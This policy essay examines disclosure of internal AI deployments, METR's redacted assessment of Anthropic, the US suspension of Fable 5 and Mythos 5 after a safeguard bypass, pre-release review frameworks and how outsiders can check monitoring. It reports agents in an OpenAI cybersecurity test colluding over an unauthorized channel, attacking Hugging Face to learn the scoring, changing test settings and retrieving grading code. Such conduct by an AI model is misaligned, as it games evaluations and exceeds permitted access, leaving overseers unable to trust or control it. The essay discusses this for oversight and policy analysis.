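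A useful survey would therefore have to include scientists who left and ask what they did instead. A researcher who finished the same work on Opus lost a little time. One who moved to an open model may have gotten somewhat worse results, and Anthropic can no longer monitor that work. The greatest losses would be projects that nobody started because the model wasn't available, and those don't appear in any developer's logs.

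## What the public is not told

Researchers can't study a model, or even complain about it, if they don't know it exists. Developers usually use a new model inside the company, a practice called internal deployment, before they announce it. Mythos Preview, for example, was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this period was roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, though its authors think these periods have become shorter since.

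Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but employees still can, and the model can still do harm on its own. It also keeps the model from customers, researchers and journalists who might notice a problem. Developers also withhold evidence about how fast their models are improving and details of the flaws those models find. Some of this secrecy protects the public and some protects the company's lead over its rivals, and it is often hard to tell which is which.

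### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the public could not use broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

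Vetting customers could not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved. OpenAI called it a "warning shot." In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and similar risks across the industry.

The victim of this attack was outside OpenAI, so it had its own records and could give its own account. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed a test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Outsiders have to rely much more on OpenAI's account of that incident. If a similar incident affected only a company's internal systems and the company chose not to disclose it, the public might never hear of it.

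Delaney and colleagues write that internal models can be riskier than public ones because they are often more capable and may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models. Staff also sometimes use "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety filters. A misbehaving model or a malicious employee could sabotage research, misuse the model directly or leak its weights.

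The incident undermines the idea that a withheld model is safe, and it strengthens the case for telling somebody outside OpenAI what the company's internal models can do. It doesn't mean OpenAI should have released the models it was testing, because public access would have added the risk of misuse by customers without removing the risk of a break-in during a test.

### What developers could report

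*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information for developers to disclose. The proposal also covers models sold to the public if the developer uses them for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data.

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
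|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tests; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Shows how fast internal progress is and what dangers it may bring | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Shows how much damage an internal failure could do | Exposes working methods and invites criticism of weak oversight |
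| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them | Gives outsiders some assurance and helps experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers or a misbehaving model avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Shows whether the company has prepared for trouble | Embarrasses the company, and may discourage it from looking for problems |

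One proposed answer to most of the risks of disclosure is to publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a company could tell the public that it monitors its coding agents without explaining what triggers an alert. This doesn't help much if the company is worried about embarrassment, because a regulator may also be unimpressed by weak safeguards, but that isn't a good reason to withhold the details from the regulator.

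If a developer won't report everything, Charnock and colleagues would have it start with four things: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The comparison of internal and public models would have been very useful in March 2026. A short statement that an internal model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems would have warned governments without teaching anyone how to do it. It might also have encouraged rivals to seek the same ability, but Anthropic told them the same thing in April.

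Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record may later prove them wrong. This seems optimistic, since a record can expose a false claim only if someone eventually sees the real figures, which may never happen for a model that stays inside the company.

### When a new model should trigger a report

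Delaney and colleagues want the developer to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe. It would cover the means, motive and opportunity of both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses one.

A model has the means to sabotage research if it could do so without anyone noticing. Tests in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved might provide evidence about motive. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well the company monitors it. Arguments that a model lacks the means will probably fail first, since each new model is more capable. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, although motive is hard to measure and models sometimes fake good behaviour.

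The scheme applies to a system that is riskier than anything the developer has released. If the system undermines the previous safety case, the developer should update the case within 14 days. Otherwise, it should report every three months, in case many small changes have added up.

On that timetable, a regulator would have received a report on Mythos Preview by about 10 March, two weeks after staff began using it and four weeks before the public announcement. With quarterly reports alone, the chance of one coming due before the announcement would have been only about 46% (42 days out of about 91), assuming the model's first day of use fell at random between two reports.

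The material on employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because disloyal staff could use a description of how the company catches them to avoid being caught. Public summaries could also leave out other sensitive details. But a developer that omits a recommended kind of evidence should explain why, and every report should include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. These two rules would be a small burden on companies and would help readers distinguish a deliberate omission from something the company never checked.

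### Gaps in the law

Existing laws leave most of these details to the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares European Union rules, California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It finds gaps in what the rules cover, how they deal with change, and what regulators can find out.

The two state laws do address internal use. They require large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The federal bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover a model used only inside the company. The first version of *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found the EU's position unclear. A newer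 version interprets the EU's AI Act as probably covering a company that puts a system into service for its own use, though nobody has tested the boundaries.

Internal models also change constantly, and the developer largely decides which changes are important enough to report. Suppose a company reports any single change that raises a model's productivity by 5% or more. If it makes 60 improvements of 0.5% each between two reports, none meets the threshold, but together they raise productivity by about 35% (1.005⁶⁰ ≈ 1.35).

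The information gap is the most serious of the three. A regulator that can demand documents still has to know what to ask for, and a model used only inside the company produces no customer complaints, independent tests or press coverage to guide it. California and New York require developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the data behind them, and neither law includes a way to verify the summaries. In the EU, developers must give regulators detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for models they keep to themselves, they mostly have to provide only a general description of their safety processes. Incident reports and whistleblowers can provide some of the missing information, usually after something has gone wrong.

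### METR's redacted assessment

Anthropic let METR see far more than any of these laws require. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

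METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

Even the redacted version told the public a lot. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Without them, outsiders had been missing part of the trend. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, which is very hard to argue once the internal models are included.

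Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

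Companies have a serious safety reason to keep some methods secret. If a company has found a way to double its rate of progress, publishing the method could help rivals do the same, including some with weaker safeguards. Everyone would then have less time to prepare for more dangerous models. A rival that is already close would benefit most, as Shevlane and Dafoe's theory of disclosure predicts.

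But the reason for the redactions justifies withholding some kinds of evidence much better than others. Explaining which training methods work would help a rival much more than estimating how much they help without naming them. Anthropic also let METR publish the findings most likely to encourage a rival: AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, and METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Those findings give any company that was unsure about automating its research a good argument for doing so, and the redactions can't remove that incentive, though they can slow down copying.

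The commercial reason would justify nearly the same redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a method that speeds up research is valuable whether or not it is dangerous. Readers can't tell from the redactions which reason was decisive. The conclusion that progress is rapid doesn't help either, because it may alarm regulators and please investors.

METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. That makes the gap more important, because another expert might have reached a different answer from the same material. The published evidence doesn't settle the matter either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's estimate from test scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how difficult the tasks are assumed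 to be. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR admits the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions in the November assessment kept most of the best evidence from readers, but redactions in other reports have removed only some detail. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, having seen drafts with and without redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

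### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

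According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

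If Brinsa's account is right, this omission is harder to defend than the redactions in November. Writing "probably just under two, but possibly more" instead of "not yet two" would have told the public that the company might be at its threshold, without helping rivals any more. Anthropic may simply have wanted a clear sentence, and its central estimate did support the one it published. Still, the public learned of the doubt only in November, nearly four months after the date of the models concerned. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

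thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them as the price of getting the assessment at all. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators or a regulator could read it in confidence, which would allow a second opinion without handing the details to competitors. It wouldn't remove the risk of a leak, but Anthropic had already accepted some of that risk by showing the material to METR.

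### Secrecy about software flaws

The original terms of Project Glasswing also restricted what partners could say about the flaws they found. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes a nondisclosure agreement that kept findings inside the programme from its launch on 7 April. Anthropic disputes this, saying in a statement quoted by the security news site teiss that there was never a specific Glasswing nondisclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and their contracts provided it. In both accounts, confidentiality terms limited what partners could tell companies outside the programme.

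Quartz (2026) reports that partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and about publicity over their own involvement. For example, a bank that has just discovered a vulnerability in its systems doesn't want attackers to read about it before the bank has fixed it.

Keeping a flaw secret is a problem because companies share software. Suppose one bank finds a flaw in a program that 100 banks use, and protects only its own copy. The other 99 are still exposed, and a rule against telling them helps only an attacker who finds the same flaw. Telling them privately carries some risk of a leak, but they can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

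Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected on these grounds in a letter to Amodei. He wanted partners to be free to coordinate repairs and warn trusted organisations about urgent risks. On 18 May, Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that the company was changing its position. Partners may now say they belong to the programme. They can also share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow the usual rules of responsible disclosure.

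*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from the congressman's office, presents the change as a response to the letter. Anthropic had started telling partners about the change the week before the letter became public, so it may have acted on the letter in private or have been planning the change anyway. The new terms are better either way, because they let a partner decide who needs a warning while still allowing it to keep an unrepaired flaw from attackers. But a partner can still say nothing because it finds the news embarrassing.

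### What a hash can prove later

While a flaw is secret, the public has to take the company's word that it exists. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the report. Changing a single letter of the report would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text.

Suppose Anthropic writes a report on a flaw in April, publishes its hash (a code computed from the text) the same day, and releases the report in August, after the flaw is fixed. Anyone can compute the hash of the released report. If it matches the published hash, Anthropic had that exact text in April. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that a given altered version would produce the same code is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

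A match between a released report and its earlier hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious, or that the model found it without human help. It also is not evidence about hashes whose documents remain secret. A company could publish 100 hashes and later release 20 impressive reports, while the other 80 turned out to be mistakes. The share of reports eventually released therefore matters too, but it will take time to learn because most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch.

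An outsider could guess the wording of a very short or predictable report and check whether the hash matches. Adding a long random string to the report before computing the hash prevents this.

Anthropic could use the same method for METR's full assessment, publishing the hash now and the text in a few years, when the research methods in it are out of date. Historians and critics could then confirm that nobody had edited the text, but this would not help people who have to make decisions today.

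### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

The reasons for secrecy vary a lot from one kind of fact to another.

| Withheld fact | Safety reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Details of an unrepaired software flaw | Strong, because attackers could use them at once | Some, if the flaw is embarrassing |
| What triggers a monitoring alert | Strong, because it helps people avoid detection | Weak |
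| Methods that speed up AI research | Real, if they would help less careful developers | Strong |
| The existence and general abilities of an internal model | Weak in most cases | Strong, because rivals learn the company's plans |
| Doubts about a published safety estimate | None apparent | Strong, because doubts can alarm customers and regulators |

Publishing a flaw is much less dangerous once most users have installed the patch, so a company that withholds information for safety should be able to say what would allow it to publish. If a company wants to keep something confidential indefinitely and can't describe any harm that publication would do, there is reason to doubt that safety is its motive.

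Knowing who else has seen the information also helps readers judge why a company withholds it from the public. A company worried only about criminals or reckless rivals has little reason to hide a fact from a regulator that can keep it confidential. If it refuses the regulator too, it is more likely to be protecting its reputation or legal position. Sharing with an evaluator is weaker evidence of the company's motives when the company controls what the evaluator can publish. The evaluator can still warn readers if it is allowed to disclose how much its conclusions depend on redacted material.

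By these standards, Anthropic's November redactions seem to have had both safety and commercial motives. The company showed METR the evidence, let METR disclose the redactions, and admitted to a commercial motive, which suggests it wasn't trying to disguise one. Committing to publish the evidence after a fixed period would make the safety reason more convincing, since a roadmap from 2026 should be of little use to a leading developer a few years later.

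## Whether governments should decide on release

Developers decide whether their own models are too dangerous to sell, even though they earn money from them and most of the people a mistake would hurt are not their customers. Persuasion (2026), an online magazine, complained that Anthropic alone had judged Mythos Preview and picked the companies that would get it. A commentary on the law and policy site Just Security welcomed Anthropic's caution but called it alarming that the government had to rely on a company's goodwill instead of the law. Anthropic voluntarily consulted US security agencies about its early partners.

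Releasing a model can be profitable for its developer even when the expected harm exceeds the total benefit. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion and be worth $8 billion to users, but has a 5% chance of leading to attacks that cost other people $400 billion. The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the total benefit, so the developer should withhold the model. But if the developer would have to pay for only $10 billion of the damage, its expected cost is $0.5 billion, and releasing the model still looks profitable.

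Officials can make the opposite mistake and block a release that is worth the risk. If the chance of an attack were 1%, the expected harm would be $4 billion, less than the $10 billion in benefits. But an official who approves the release gets the blame for any attack and none of the benefits, so blocking it is safer for that official's career.

Critics also doubt that governments have enough experts for this work. The main US testing body, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, it lost one director within days in April and the next after a few months, and has had no permanent leader since. It also suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. CAISI can still do useful work, as its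 assessment of Kimi K3 showed, but it would struggle to review every leading model on that budget.

Governments may also act without explaining themselves, or use their control over access to help friendly companies and their own country's firms. In a June essay quoted by the law professor Rozenshtein, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, but with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The same month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models.

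### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic told officials several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and they didn't object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around one of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

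Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the bypass the same day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

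Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and didn't explain the threat.

In a formal order that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check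 its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific leading AI model.

The bypass may not have been the only reason. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk." Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency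 (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the legal basis of the order and the tests behind it. They also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

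On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of about 100 approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Many of Anthropic's partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5.

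### What Anthropic changed

The main change was the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, though the dozens of blocked attempts should attract attention.

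The classifier also produced more false positives in routine coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 was more restricted than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article on deeplearning.ai. Ending the dispute therefore also inconvenienced programmers who had nothing to do with it.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If that judgement covered the old safeguards too, it supports the return of Fable 5 but makes the suspension harder to defend.

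Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give selected agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models, before a broad release.
- It will tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

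Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. But officials now had a promise of early access to safeguards as well as models, which would let them look for ways around the safeguards before millions of people were using the product.

### Was the response proportionate?

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do the same work, to see how much the bypass would help an attacker. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

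Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but someone outside the company also thought the report showed little danger. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI.

The comparison shows that attackers could have found these particular flaws with other models, but not whether the same technique would have unlocked Fable 5's stronger abilities on harder problems. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than a similar answer from GPT-5.5, and a short pause to test the technique further would have been reasonable.

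The order went much further than that. It had no announced end date, and it covered Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were using with fewer safeguards by design. A bypass of Fable 5's classifiers was not evidence that those defenders had become dangerous. The order also could not stop anyone from using Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Regulators have good reason to worry about a company that dismisses warnings, but its attitude should not replace evidence of how much harm a model could do. Officials have published none to counter Anthropic's tests.

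The legal case for the order also looks weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground," because the rules it relied on were not written for publicly available AI services. Users of such services receive a model's answers but not the model file. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the order targeted the models themselves, even though the Commerce Department does not interpret a user's potential access to controlled information as an export.

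On the published evidence, pausing Fable 5's cybersecurity work for a few days would have been defensible, but suspending both models worldwide for more than two weeks was not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing leading models, since none can resist every bypass attempt. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that there were no rules for switching off a model.

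### A scale for rating bypasses

Part of the problem in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass, or "jailbreak", was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that scores each bypass on four criteria. It is developing the scale with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other partners.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
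|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do as much | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the bypass into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
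| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the factor were five, for example, a critical bypass would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

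Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow bypass revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer couldn't fix the bypass soon, or if attackers could combine it with another unresolved bypass.

Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had let an AI model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

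By this test, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0, since other models could do the same work. That rating seems right for the flaws in the report. But the score depends on which tasks the assessors try, so a bypass could look harmless because nobody had yet used it on a difficult target. A developer rating a bypass of its own model also has an incentive to stop looking once it finds another tool that can do the same thing.

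As with marginal risk, the baseline can change. If a rival releases a more dangerous model, a bypass that was serious last month may drop to CJS-0 even though attackers have become more capable. The new rating would still show how urgent it is to fix that bypass, but not whether the public is safe.

With the scale, Anthropic and the government could have argued about specifics in June. For example, they could have asked independent testers to determine the capability score instead of arguing about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously. But a rating alone can't determine when a government may suspend a model. That requires a law that says who decides and how a developer can appeal.

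### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before OpenAI publicly launched its next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

On 26 June OpenAI gave a limited preview to about 20 organisations, which it did not name. In a memo to employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly said the government was approving access "customer by customer." The public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation.

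OpenAI had rated Sol, the strongest version, below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI accepted the preview as the best route to a wider release, but said such a government process should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders and other users.

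CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light," a White House official replied that the government neither required nor granted permission and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

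That was accurate in that the request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Someone familiar with the June order had told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime," because companies would no longer defy the White House. OpenAI may have been willing to cooperate anyway, since it had been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's suspension.

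The preview was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because nobody lost a model they already depended on. But it gave about 20 organisations a two-week advantage, and the public couldn't see who they were or why they qualified. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the concern that a government could use such a delay to influence how a model describes political subjects. There is no evidence of such interference with GPT-5.6, where the known concerns were about hacking, but a private approval process makes it hard to rule out.

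The preview has ended, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The administration wanted to replace such improvised arrangements with a regular process for sharing models before release.

### Sharing models with the government before release

President Trump had ordered officials to design that process on 2 June, before the dispute over Fable 5. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified threshold for hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

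The order says its section on sharing models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI. But ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence under export law. A promise that one process is voluntary gives developers limited reassurance if the government can use a different power to stop a release.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration didn't publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Nolan also cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said the framework defined neither condition clearly. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment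 and limit its own employees' access, which could reduce the risks of internal deployment.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. This spares small developers some work, but it is a strange omission in a safety review because nobody can withdraw these models once they are released. Some open-weight companies also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

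Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group, had argued after Mythos that no developer should decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. It also objected to the secret framework, saying that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. The government has a good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But publishing the deadlines, the officials responsible or the right to appeal probably wouldn't help an attacker.

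Foreign users have even less say. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order and the export controls moved decisions about access out of open politics and into US national security policy. A hospital in London could lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, and its staff could neither examine the evidence nor vote out the officials responsible.

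The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and sharing remained voluntary in November. The administration's new AI task force began work in October with 120 days to deliver its report, and it told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December, companies that had signed a separate accord with the administration agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

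Some members of Congress want mandatory reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and would extend the review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

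| Arrangement | When the government acts | What the developer has to do | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | After release | Get a licence to serve foreign nationals | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Before general release | Nothing by law, but OpenAI agreed to start with about 20 organisations | Ended in July |
| August framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing, because sharing is voluntary | Agreed but unpublished as of September |
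| American AI Security Act | For 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension | Share the model and generally follow the NSA's recommendations | In committee in November |

The NSA has security clearances and experience that most outside testers lack, but it is used to secrecy. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can see and question its decisions. A civilian agency could lead the process, ask the NSA to test models' hacking abilities, and publish the reasons for its decisions without the classified details.

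Gottheimer's bill would also let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the required review on time. This would prevent officials from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline, so the law would work only if Congress paid for enough testers.

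## How outsiders can check that monitoring works

If a government allows the release of a dangerous model because the developer monitors its use, officials need to know whether the monitoring works. In 2024 they had little information for judging this. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) found that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing usage information with public bodies, and that reports of AI incidents came only from voluntary programmes. It also warned that letting governments scan people's chats limits political freedom, so outsiders need ways to check the monitoring without reading everyone's conversations.

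A company that says it monitors for misuse may be making four separate claims:

- The monitoring runs on all traffic.
- It detects the misuse it should.
- Staff act on the flags.
- The company uses the records for nothing else.

Customers care most about how the company uses their records. For everyone else, safety depends on coverage, detection and action together:

share of serious misuse stopped = share monitored × share of that flagged × share of flags acted on

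If a company monitors 95% of serious misuse, flags 80% of what it monitors and acts on 90% of those flags, it stops about 68% of serious misuse. If attackers found the gap in coverage and sent half of the misuse through it, the company would stop only 36%, even with the same classifier and staff.

Outsiders can check a company's monitoring by working inside the company, relying on legally required audits and reports, asking for technical proof, or submitting harmful test cases without warning. Each method suits some claims better than others.

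| Method | Runs on all traffic | Detects what it should | Staff act on flags | Records used for nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, with access to systems and traffic counts | Yes, if they can run their own tests | Yes, with case files and free access to staff | Partly |
| Legal audits and incident reports | If the company has promised it in writing | Weakly | If the company has promised it in writing | Very little |
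| Attestation, logs and customer-held keys | For requests that somebody checks | No | Partly, from the times and outcomes in a log | Yes, until data leaves the protected system |
| Unannounced test cases | For the routes tested | Yes, for the kinds of case tested | Yes | Hardly at all |

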